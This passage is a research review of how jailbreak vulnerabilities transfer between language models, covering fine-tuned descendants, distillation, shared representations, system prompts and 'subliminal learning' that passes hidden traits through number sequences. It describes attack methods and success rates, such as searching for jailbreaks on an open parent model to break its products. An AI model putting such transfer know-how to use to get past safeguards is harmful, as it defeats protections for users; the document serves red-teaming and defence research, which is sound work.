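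*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, also have substantially different attack success rates despite similar capabilities. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly harder to break. Capability alone is therefore a poor predictor of how two models from the same company will compare in resisting attacks.

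All of these comparisons are of how often models break. A large change between generations makes an older model's ASR a bad estimate of a newer one's, but the two models could still share many vulnerabilities. For example, if every attack that works on Gemini 3 Pro also works on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a tester could reuse the attacks that worked on 2.5 Pro and expect some to succeed on 3 Pro.

### Size and reasoning

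Model size has no consistent effect on how often jailbreaks succeed. They succeeded about twice as often on the smaller LLaVA 1.6 model as on the larger one, but HarmBench found little difference between sizes within its model families. Developers often train different sizes separately, so a gap between two sizes may also reflect differences in pretraining or safety training.

Reasoning before answering also has mixed effects. In the 2025 competition, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to break overall, but extra reasoning time made almost no difference to o3-mini. In the 2026 transfer test, 30% of the injections succeeded against the version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that reasons, compared with 35% against the version that doesn't.

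The Kimi result probably understates the gap between the two versions, because the injections included some that people had found on the reasoning version. But Moonshot released the versions as separate models, so differences in their training could also explain the gap. The o3-mini comparison avoids this problem because it changes only how long the same model reasons.

### Post-training

Post-training is a more likely source of large differences. Nihal and colleagues gave Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3 models extra training to resist particular styles of conversation. This lowered the ASR for those styles by 15 to 32 percentage points more than for other styles. Two copies of one model can therefore end up with different weak points after fairly little further training.

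Something similar could explain the Anthropic results. Adding training data on cybersecurity to one model and on child safety to the next would produce contrasts like those between Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco takes the fall in the child-safety rate as a sign that targeted fixes work. Without details of how Anthropic trained the models, this remains a reasonable guess, and filters could produce the same pattern.

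### Filters for some models and topics

A company can put a filter on one model and leave it off another, or build a filter that covers only a few topics. Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute tests models for several leading companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he says the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

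Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment by companies, which can mean separate filters or additional training. The latest models from different providers took the team between about 30 minutes and five hours, so times varied more between topics on a single model (a factor of 30) than between providers (a factor of ten). Davies acknowledges that time is a rough measure because it depends on which attacks the testers already know.

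Two testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose a company puts a strong biology filter on its most capable model and none on its cheaper one. A tester who tries biological requests would find the two models very different, while a tester who tries insults or fraud might find them equally weak. Both results are possible even if the underlying models are almost the same.

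A filter that covers all of a company's models makes them look more alike than they are. A jailbreak that gets past the filter on one model will probably get past it on the others, though the models themselves may still respond differently to the request.

### System prompts

Even a single model can give very different results depending on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a business puts before each conversation, such as a role to play or a list of topics to avoid. Helm and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 4B with 100 system prompts that another model had written to resemble real uses. The prompts included safety rules, personas, writing styles and limits on the format of answers.

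The researchers tested each version on the same 2,622 prompts they had used in their survey of 82 models. The ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. Without any system prompt, Gemma had been close to the survey's median, so the researchers made a fairly typical model either resistant or highly vulnerable without retraining it.

The phrase-matching judge may account for some of this range, because a system prompt that sets an unusual voice or a strict answer format could change how the model words its refusals. A refusal in a pirate's voice might contain none of the listed phrases and so count as a successful jailbreak. Judging responses by meaning might give a narrower range, though with a gap of 57 points, a substantial real effect could remain.

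The best defences varied less between versions than the success rates did. The researchers chose the most protective refusal example for each of 21 versions, and the same example was chosen for ten of them. Examples chosen this way also worked better than random ones on 91% of the other versions. As in the larger survey, a good example may make any version more cautious, so this is weak evidence that the same prompts jailbreak different versions.

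For customers, the system prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Two businesses that use the same Gemma model with different system prompts may face very different risks, and a published ASR for that model may not describe either well. Surveys that compare providers usually hold the system prompt fixed or leave it out, as Helm and colleagues did with their 82 models. This makes the comparison fairer but removes one of the main differences between a company's deployed models.

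## Models built on another company's weights

The company that releases a model may not have done most of its training. Pretraining is expensive, so many developers start from weights that another company has published and train them further. If jailbreak vulnerabilities carry over with the weights, two models from different companies could share more of them than two models from the same company.

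### One company's name on another's weights

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models alongside R1, its large reasoning model. It made them by training other companies' models on reasoning that R1 had written. According to software developer Simon Willison's blog, four were built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models and two on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. All six carry DeepSeek's name, so DeepSeek is their provider, although Alibaba or Meta did the pretraining. NVIDIA's page for the smaller Llama-based model, *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, describes it as a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B and includes Meta's licence among the terms.

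The two Llama-based models could inherit different things from Meta. The 70B model started from a version Meta had already trained to refuse, while the 8B model started from a base model.

Helm and colleagues' survey lists the 70B model under DeepSeek and Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B under NVIDIA, although both descend from Llama 3.3. Both fell into the cluster of models that reason at length. The researchers name eight models in that cluster, none of them Meta's own. Further training can apparently change a model's answers enough to hide its origin, though the survey's limit on answer length may also have made reasoning models look alike.

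Labels like these can hide the effect of related weights. Suppose that vulnerability profiles correlate at 0.9 between models with related weights and at 0.6 between all others. If half of the same-company pairs in a survey have unrelated weights, the same-company average is only 0.75. Pairs with related weights from different companies also raise the different-company average above 0.6. The survey would then find a weak provider effect even though related weights had a strong effect.

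Smaller companies also build products on other companies' weights. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reports that Replit and Phind publicly say they fine-tuned well-known open models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. An attacker who knows which open model a product came from can study that model in private.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

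Tan and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps. They started with eight open chat models (three Llama models, two Qwen models, and one each from DeepSeek, Google and Baichuan) and made five fine-tuned versions of each, two trained on general instructions, two on programming and one on school mathematics. The parent models had all received safety training, and the 40 descendants still refused nearly all plain harmful requests.

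The researchers then ran one standard automated attack in three ways. They searched for jailbreaks on the descendant itself, on its parent, or on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna together. (Vicuna also descends from Llama 2.) These are the success rates on requests from HarmBench, averaged over each parent's five descendants:

| Parent | Found on the descendant | Found on its parent | Found on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna |
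|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.8% | 25.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.2% | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.0% | 24.2% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 64.6% | 25.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 57.0% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.0% | 31.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 41.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 68.6% | 40.8% | 21.4% |

Excluding Llama 2 7B, jailbreaks found on a model's own parent worked 23.7% of the time on average, compared with 10.4% for those found on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna. The difference ranged from under 2 percentage points for DeepSeek to 28 for Qwen 2.5.

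Jailbreaks found on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna almost never worked on descendants of Meta's other two models, but they worked 13.9% of the time on descendants of the five models from other companies, so the company name would have been a misleading guide to which models shared vulnerabilities. Direct attacks broke the descendants of Llama 3 8B 70.0% of the time, so those models weren't especially resistant.

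Descendants also inherit a parent's vulnerabilities only in part. Jailbreaks found on a parent worked on its descendant 30% to 59% as often as those found directly on the descendant. The paper's measure is lower than an ordinary transfer rate because it divides the number of prompts that break both models by all the requests tried, including those where the attack failed on the parent.

A shared parent makes transfer more likely, but a strong enough attack may not need one. Tan and colleagues also designed a stronger attack that favours prompts likely to survive fine-tuning. In the paper's first version, prompts found on Llama 2 7B broke its descendants 54% to 69% of the time, while prompts from five other parents, including Llama 2 13B, succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. For the revised version, the team changed how it searched for prompts, and success rates then exceeded 60% for many mismatched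 pairs of parent and descendant. Matched pairs still usually did better, at 62% to 83%, but prompts found on Qwen 7B worked better on a DeepSeek descendant than on Qwen's own.

### Evidence from inside the parent

Tan and colleagues investigated why some jailbreaks carry over by recording the parent's internal activity as it processed each prompt. They trained a simple classifier on these recordings to predict which prompts would also break a descendant. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the revised paper, they tested the classifiers on descendants not used in training and found that predictions improved with recordings from deeper layers of the network.

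The classifier used only the parent's activity, so the parent must contain some information about which jailbreaks will survive fine-tuning. That information could simply be how strong each prompt is, since strong prompts tend to work on many models.

An intervention gives better evidence that these features matter. When the researchers made the same kind of search favour prompts with these features, average success on the descendants of Llama 2 7B rose from 24.4% to 56.6%. But the features may not be specific to one lineage, because prompts from the stronger attack also often broke other companies' models.

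Every parent had been through both pretraining and safety training, so the experiment also can't separate what the descendants inherited from each. The difference matters because models with the same base can have different attack success rates (ASRs), as HarmBench found for Vicuna and Meta's own Llama 2 chat models.

### What weakens the inheritance

The type of fine-tuning made only a modest difference. Across the eight parent models, the stronger attack succeeded on an average of 75.1% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions, and 77.0% when the team instead froze the original weights and trained a small add-on. The average fell to 66.9% when they followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Storing the weights at lower precision, as companies often do to save memory, had little effect.

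New safety data helped somewhat more, at least for some models. Tan and colleagues tried several defences on the descendants of four parents (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B), with these average results:

| Defence | Success of the stronger attack |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Adding harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data | 65.4% |
| Training the model to take account of a request's intent | 59.7% |
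| Training that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers | 58.8% |
| Secretly rearranging the parent's weights before fine-tuning | 25.2% |

Adding refusals cut the success rate by 15.6 points for the Gemma descendants but by only 3.0 points for the Llama 2 7B descendants. In the first version of the paper, the team added up to 2,000 safety examples to one Llama 2 7B descendant, and the success rate fell from nearly 60% to no lower than 42%.

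The team designed the last defence in the table, and its success is puzzling. It reorders and rescales the parent's weights without changing any output, so any jailbreak that worked on the parent still works on the rearranged copy. The protection can only come from the fine-tuning that follows, which must proceed differently when it starts from the rearranged weights. If so, how a developer fine-tunes may matter more than the comparison between ordinary methods suggests.

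All the fine-tuning was light. The team made one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, which took about 45 minutes on eight high-end chips for a typical 7-billion-parameter model. Varying the learning rate and the number of passes made no consistent difference for one Llama 2 descendant. But a company that trains an open model for weeks could change it far more, so the experiment is weak evidence about such products.

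### The DeepSeek 8B model

Lineage might also explain an odd gap between models that carry DeepSeek's name. Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, disguised harmful requests by altering their characters and sent them to seven open models. Four of these were small R1 models, with the following success rates by type of disguise:

| Model | Invisible and control characters | Look-alike letters | Altered word structure | Encodings | Average |
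|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 84% | 80% | 70% | 78% | 78.0% |
| 8B | 28% | 26% | 66% | 40% | 40.0% |
| 14B | 82% | 86% | 86% | 60% | 78.5% |
| 32B | 56% | 56% | 72% | 72% | 64.0% |

Sarabamoun suggests that the 8B model had different safety training or fine-tuning from the others. Another possible explanation is that it was the only Llama model, while the other three were Qwen models.

The paper identifies the models only by short tags in the style of Ollama, a tool for running open models. In Ollama's list, the 7B, 14B and 32B tags refer to the Qwen-based models from January 2025. The 8B tag is ambiguous because Ollama changed which model it refers to. Willison reports that the tag originally downloaded the model based on Llama 3.1 8B, but now downloads DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. According to LM Studio's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF* page, DeepSeek made the newer model by training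 Alibaba's Qwen3 8B Base on the reasoning of a newer version of R1.

The switch came shortly after DeepSeek released the new model in late May 2025, and Sarabamoun's paper is dated 21 August. An 8B model downloaded that summer would have been the Qwen3 version, but an older copy would still have been the Llama version. The paper doesn't give a download date or exact checkpoint, so readers can't tell from the published details which version Sarabamoun tested.

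The 8B model was built on either Llama or Qwen3, while the other three were built on Qwen 2.5. If it was the Llama version, the contrast is between Meta's weights and Alibaba's. If it was the Qwen3 version, all four models started from Alibaba's weights, and the 8B model differed in having a newer base model and a newer teacher model. The result is consistent with an effect of lineage, but it isn't evidence that Llama's weights made the model harder to jailbreak.

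The test is also small. Every attack was a variant of one of ten requests, and a keyword-based judge did most of the scoring. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 scored attempts per type of disguise and a standard error of up to 7 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 38-point gap in the averages, but ten other requests might have produced a different gap. The 14B and 32B models are 14.5 points apart though both come from Qwen 2.5, so building on the same model family doesn't guarantee similar scores either.

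### Why image attacks rarely transferred

An earlier study of image attacks, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the idea that vulnerabilities are inherited. It tested more than 40 open models that accept images as well as text. Each model has a vision component that encodes the image, a language model that writes the answer, and a small connector that translates between them.

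Researchers adjusted the pixels of an image until it made a model answer harmful requests, and repeated this separately for 30 models. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for but had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same language model or vision component. Images made to jailbreak eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found exceptions only among models that were nearly identical. They began with one model and made variants from the same starting weights, changing one detail of the training each time. An image that scored about 87.5% for harmful, useful answers on the original had these effects on the variants:

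| Change in training | Score with the image | Score without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | 40–60% | about 15% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | about 40% | about 30% |
| Training the connector alone first | No transfer | – |

Attacking eight close relatives at once raised the score on most of these models nearly to its maximum. The exception was again the model whose connector was first trained alone.

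That exception suggests that the connector is part of the explanation. Because it was first trained alone, the connector started joint training from a different state, and this was enough to stop the transfer. Two models can therefore contain the same language model but process an image differently before it reaches the language model.

The researchers also suggest that images give an attacker too much freedom. An attack that adds 20 tokens of text has roughly 10^100 possibilities, while an image of the size they used has about 10^2,000,000. The search can therefore easily find an image that exploits only one model's quirks.

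These findings are compatible with text jailbreaks being inherited. The fine-tuned models that Tan and colleagues studied started with all of their parent's weights and take in text the same way the parent does. Most of the image models shared only some of their parts, and each had separately learned the connector that images pass through. Image jailbreaks did transfer when the whole system had a common starting point, as a parent and its fine-tuned descendant do. Two products with the same language model may therefore share text jailbreaks but not image jailbreaks.

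Image attacks also transferred less well after further training, while the text jailbreaks still worked well after light fine-tuning. The greater freedom of image attacks could explain this too, but neither study tested both kinds of attack on the same descendants. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image attacks are impossible, and other ways of making the images might work better.

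### Checking a model's lineage

When a company doesn't say which model it built on, outsiders can sometimes find out. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) treats this as a yes-or-no question of whether a suspect model was derived from a known one, for example by further training, or trained independently. A test can wrongly match unrelated models (a false positive) or miss one derived from the known model (a false negative).

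Tan and colleagues cite earlier methods that identify a model's parent from its answers alone with over 90% accuracy. Such a figure can be misleading when most of the pairs tested are unrelated. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes a test of this kind, uses a benchmark with 98 related pairs of models and 672 unrelated ones. A method that called every pair unrelated would be right 87% of the time but would identify no descendants.

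Because a false accusation can have legal consequences, *Stemma* also measures how many descendants a method finds when it wrongly matches only 1% of unrelated pairs. That rate still allows about seven false matches in the benchmark, and checking one suspect model against 1,000 unrelated models would produce ten on average.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, look for a model's parent by comparing the tokens that models are most likely to produce in response to a fixed set of probes. They tested the method on five DeepSeek R1 distillations whose parents are known. The true parent ranked first for one distillation and second for the other four (an average rank of 1.8), so the method is good at narrowing the search but often misses the exact parent.

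The method also ranks a related pair above an unrelated one about 90% of the time. This falls to 87% when it uses just the five most likely tokens, which some services reveal. Someone with access to the weights can compare activity inside the models instead, but comparing it a quarter of the way through the network ranks the pairs correctly only 72% of the time.

For those with access to the weights, *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to trace a model's lineage, using "refusal vectors", which are patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany refusals. If these patterns survive fine-tuning, they could help explain why some jailbreaks survive it too. Chang and colleagues found that the vulnerability profiles of their small models can also carry a trace of the pretraining run.

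A close match doesn't always mean shared weights. Wu and colleagues report these average similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Relationship | Similarity | Corrected for shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained independently on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from the same parent | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Other relatives from the same developer | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

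Models trained separately on the same data looked even more alike than models with a common parent. This is a serious problem for a company trying to prove that a competitor copied its weights. It matters less to a tester choosing which jailbreaks to try first, because models trained on the same data may also fail on many of the same prompts.

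## Similar internal representations and training on another model's outputs

A developer can make one model resemble another without copying weights by training it on the other's outputs. In 2023, this was one explanation for why some jailbreaks worked better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's.

### The Vicuna explanation

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find strings of characters that made open models answer harmful requests. They searched mainly on Vicuna, a Llama model trained on ChatGPT's responses, and then tried the strings on commercial models with 388 requests. These were the success rates, in per cent:

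| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| String found on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| String found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna was in effect a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer well between a model and its distilled copies.

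The strings found on Vicuna alone give the cleanest test, and they don't clearly support this explanation. They worked about as often on Google's PaLM 2 as on GPT-3.5, although Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's outputs and not on PaLM 2's. However, the attack got eight tries per request on PaLM 2 and counted as a success if any response was harmful, while it got only one try on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Its single-try success rate on PaLM 2 could have been anywhere from 4% to 32%. The strings also worked as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. Either the two OpenAI models shared weaknesses, or the source of Vicuna's training data mattered less than the explanation implies.

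The Claude results are harder to interpret. Adding Guanaco, another open model, to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. The choice of source models, or luck in finding a string that works, can therefore matter as much as which company made the target. The researchers also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had blocked some attempts.

They proposed a better test: distil Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and see whether attacks then work better on the originals. One of their own results is partial evidence, since strings found on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of target models. But if the explanation is right, Claude in particular should become easier to break, and an average over many targets can't show that.

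### Comparing models from the inside

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) came much closer to the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed. The paper is the published version of the 2025 paper that introduced jailbreak strength. It covers 20 open models (seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen) and applies 33 types of jailbreak to each of 313 harmful requests, for 10,329 prompts.

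The researchers asked whether jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces as it reads a prompt. Outsiders can measure behavioural distance from a model's answers alone, but they need its weights to compare representations, so they can't make this comparison for Claude or GPT models.

Two models' representations can't be compared number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and the same position can mean different things. The researchers instead compared which prompts each model treats as similar:

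1. They gave every model about 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its representation of each prompt's last token, at a layer about 80% of the way through the network.
2. For each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 prompts with the closest representations.
3. For each pair of models, they counted the links that both models had and divided by the number that at least one had.

If A and B are the two models' sets of links, then

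similarity = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose four prompts are about baking bread, baking a cake, planning a party and writing an invitation, and each is linked only to its nearest neighbour. Model A links bread to cake, cake to bread, party to invitation and invitation to party. Model B has the same links except that it links party to cake. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 0.6.

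This score is lower than the share of neighbours the two models have in common, which is three out of four here. If that share is s, the score is s ÷ (2 − s). Two models with randomly chosen neighbours would score about 0.005. Scores above 0.5, which require more than two-thirds of neighbours in common, were rare in the study.

### Measuring transfer without counting weak targets twice

In the attack competitions, a high transfer rate could simply mean that the target was easy to break. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by asking whether a prompt's strength on model A predicts which prompts break model B. They counted B as broken if the most harmful of several responses passed a threshold. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which has a simple meaning:

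AUROC = probability that a prompt that broke B was stronger on A than a prompt that did not break B

An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on A predicts success on B no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. Suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on model A, and only the first and third break model B. The success was stronger on A in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. The researchers calculated the AUROC in both directions and averaged the results.

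In a sample of ten responses per prompt, nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score. Using only one response per prompt would therefore have made many pairs of models look less alike than they are.

### Similar models share jailbreaks, but so do some dissimilar ones

Jailbreaks generally transferred more strongly between models with more similar internal representations. Highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Testers can therefore expect two models with very similar representations to share jailbreaks, but low similarity doesn't rule out shared jailbreaks.

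One reason is that the AUROC corrects for a target model that is easy to jailbreak, but not for prompts that are strong against almost every model. Because of such prompts, strength on one model predicts success on another, however different the models' internal representations are.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that text attacks transfer readily because language models take in text in much the same form. Attacks that act directly on a model's representations should transfer only when the two models' internal geometries correlate. In the paper's experiments, these representation attacks jailbroke the language models they were made for but failed on others. The same argument would also explain why the image attacks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied rarely transferred, since each model had its own connector.

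The trend could also partly reflect which company made each model. Each of the three families comes from one company, so 57 of the 190 possible pairs share both a family and a provider. If those pairs have similar representations and also share jailbreaks because of common safety data, they would create a correlation between similarity and transfer even if similarity had no effect on transfer. The researchers report the trend for all pairs together. Plotting only the 133 cross-company pairs would show how much of the trend remains.

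The same concern applies to the finding that the relationship is tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six models are that large, which makes 15 pairs. Three of those pairs are between Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and another is between two Qwen models.

### Training on another company's harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar. They trained a "student" model from one company on the answers that a "teacher" model from another company gave to about 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless.

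Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. To prevent this, the team added 5,120 refusals that the student itself had written before the training. Each student went through the data once, with these effects on its similarity to the teacher:

| Teacher | Student | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Up by 0.10–0.12 |
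| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Up by 0.10–0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Almost none |

For the first pair, this means that the share of neighbours on which the two models agreed rose from about 44% to 59%.

The researchers then took the prompts that were strong jailbreaks on the student and tested them on the teacher. Transfer rose in all three cross-company pairs, at every threshold the team used to define a strong jailbreak. Attacks built against a distilled student also worked better on the teacher than attacks built against the original student.

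The fourth pair is the most relevant to whether models from the same provider share vulnerabilities, because both models come from one family. The researchers suggest that distillation barely changed the pair's similarity because developers often distil a family's smaller models from larger ones, or train them all on the same data. If so, two models from one company may already be about as similar as this kind of training can make them, and training a competitor's model on their answers can bring it part of the way to that level of similarity. However, one within-family pair is weak evidence for a general rule.

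### Does similarity cause the transfer?

The experiment shows that this training increased transfer. It is less clear that similar representations were the reason, because distillation changes other things too.

Training can also change how readily the student refuses. The teacher stayed the same, so transfer could rise only if the set of prompts that strongly jailbroke the student changed. Suppose ten prompts break the student before training and five of them also break the teacher, for a transfer rate of 50%. If the added refusals make the student resist the five weakest prompts, and four of the remaining five work on the teacher, the rate rises to 80% even though the student has become no more like the teacher.

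Researchers could test this by training a control student on the same refusals, along with harmless answers that it or a third company's model wrote. If jailbreaks that worked on the control student transferred to the teacher just as well, the extra refusals or the further training would be the more likely cause.

The timing also fits poorly with the causal claim, because similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same pattern. The researchers think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole network. Their choice of layer was at least reasonable, since when Tan and colleagues predicted which jailbreaks would carry over to fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, accuracy levelled off at around 75% from about the 15th layer, roughly halfway through the network. Measuring several layers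 during distillation would show whether any of them tracks transfer more closely.

The result is promising but preliminary, since it comes from three pairs and one training setting. Angell and colleagues write that distillation "systematically" increases transfer, which seems fair. They also make a stronger claim, that transfer is a consequence of similar representations and not "a fragile byproduct of safety training". But when Chang and colleagues changed only the safety data, vulnerability profiles became much less alike, so safety training clearly affects which jailbreaks two models share.

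### Why personas transfer better than ciphers

Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks, which ask a model to play a character, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request in a code. They think this is because personas use ordinary language, which different models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model.

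Differences in ability could produce the same pattern. A cipher works only on a model that can decode the request but whose safety training doesn't cover encoded text. A small model may fail to decode it, and a large one may decode it and recognise the harm. Personas aren't limited in this way, because almost any chat model can play a character. Comparing models that decode a cipher equally well would help separate the two explanations.

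A persona jailbreak that works on two Claude models is weak evidence of a provider effect, because it would probably work on many other models too. A cipher that works on both but on hardly any other models would be stronger evidence. A survey that mostly tests personas could therefore find little difference between same-provider and cross-provider pairs, even if the providers' models have distinctive weaknesses.

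### Traits hidden in numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that don't appear in the training data at all. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect "subliminal learning" in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences.
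3. The researchers delete any response that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the cat.

If a weakness to certain jailbreaks can spread in the same way, a developer could pass it from one model to the next without any sign of it in the training data. Whether this would produce a provider effect depends on how closely related the teacher and student models must be for the weakness to spread.

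In the original experiments, traits passed mainly between models with the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student built from the same model can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, so it comes to love cats too. In a different model, that direction may represent something else.

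The test was whether applying the shift made a model better at predicting text a teacher had written. It helped reliably when both came from the same model. It was much less reliable between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer, and OLMo's shifts made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. But shifts carried over between two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one of which reasons before it answers. This fits the idea that closely related models can pass traits to each other, but the test measured prediction and did not train one version on the other's output.

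### How much the shared starting weights matter

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open models whose starting weights and training data are known, and trained control students on numbers from teachers with no favourite animal. The table gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control student did, and the median increase in that probability among those students.

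| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Typical increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
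| OLMo: training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest figures are higher than chance would explain, so the effect doesn't require a common starting point. But it is far stronger when teacher and student are the same model. The Pythia models in the first four rows share a developer, recipe, design and size, yet changing the starting weights and the order of the data removes most of the effect.

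Shared starting weights alone helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. They also didn't seem to make models' jailbreak vulnerabilities more similar. Chang and colleagues found that models sharing only their starting weights had vulnerability profiles no more alike than models sharing only the order of their data. They had few base models to compare, so there could still be a modest difference in either direction.

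Traits can also pass weakly between models from different companies. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in only a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

### A fragile effect, and an unanswered question about OpenAI

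Small changes to the experiment can make the effect disappear. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, but not when they trained all of the weights. It also largely disappeared when they tested the student with a different system prompt from the one used in training. However, Tang and colleagues transferred traits while training all of a Pythia model's weights.

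The effect also depends on the model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with each model as its own teacher. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral, so being closely related to the teacher is evidently not always enough to produce it.

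OpenAI's models would be a useful test of lineage within one company. Nief and colleagues note that Cloud's team reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. A provider effect would require traits to pass between OpenAI models with different base models, which that result alone doesn't show. Outsiders can't easily test this because, according to van der Weijden and colleagues, the fine-tuning service used in the original work is no longer available.

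### Richer training data crosses more easily

Ordinary language may carry more between models than numbers do, which could explain why the number experiments seem to conflict with the distillation results, in which ordinary answers made models from different companies more alike. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites one study in which ordinary language transferred traits to a different model more readily than numbers did, and another in which ordinary language transferred them between model families. Answers in ordinary language also contain the teacher's style and its choice of what to mention, which any student model can imitate.

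A teacher's probabilities convey more information than the text it generates. In one kind of distillation, the student writes text and the teacher supplies the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues used this method to transfer an animal preference between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher built on its own base model.

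Part of the signal was visible in the higher probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, and removing those names from the training sharply reduced the effect. But developers increasingly use this kind of distillation in post-training. A company has full access to its own models' probabilities, while a competitor usually sees only the finished text. Traits could therefore spread more easily within a company than between companies, even when the company's models come from separate pretraining runs.

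Traits can also pass between separately trained models that have come to resemble each other enough. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes distilling a Pythia model into RedPajama-INCITE-3B, which has different training data and a different design. The trait passed at least as well as it did between models with the same starting weights. The two models split text into the same tokens and had learned similar relationships between them, which supports the idea that similar representations can matter for transfer even without shared weights.

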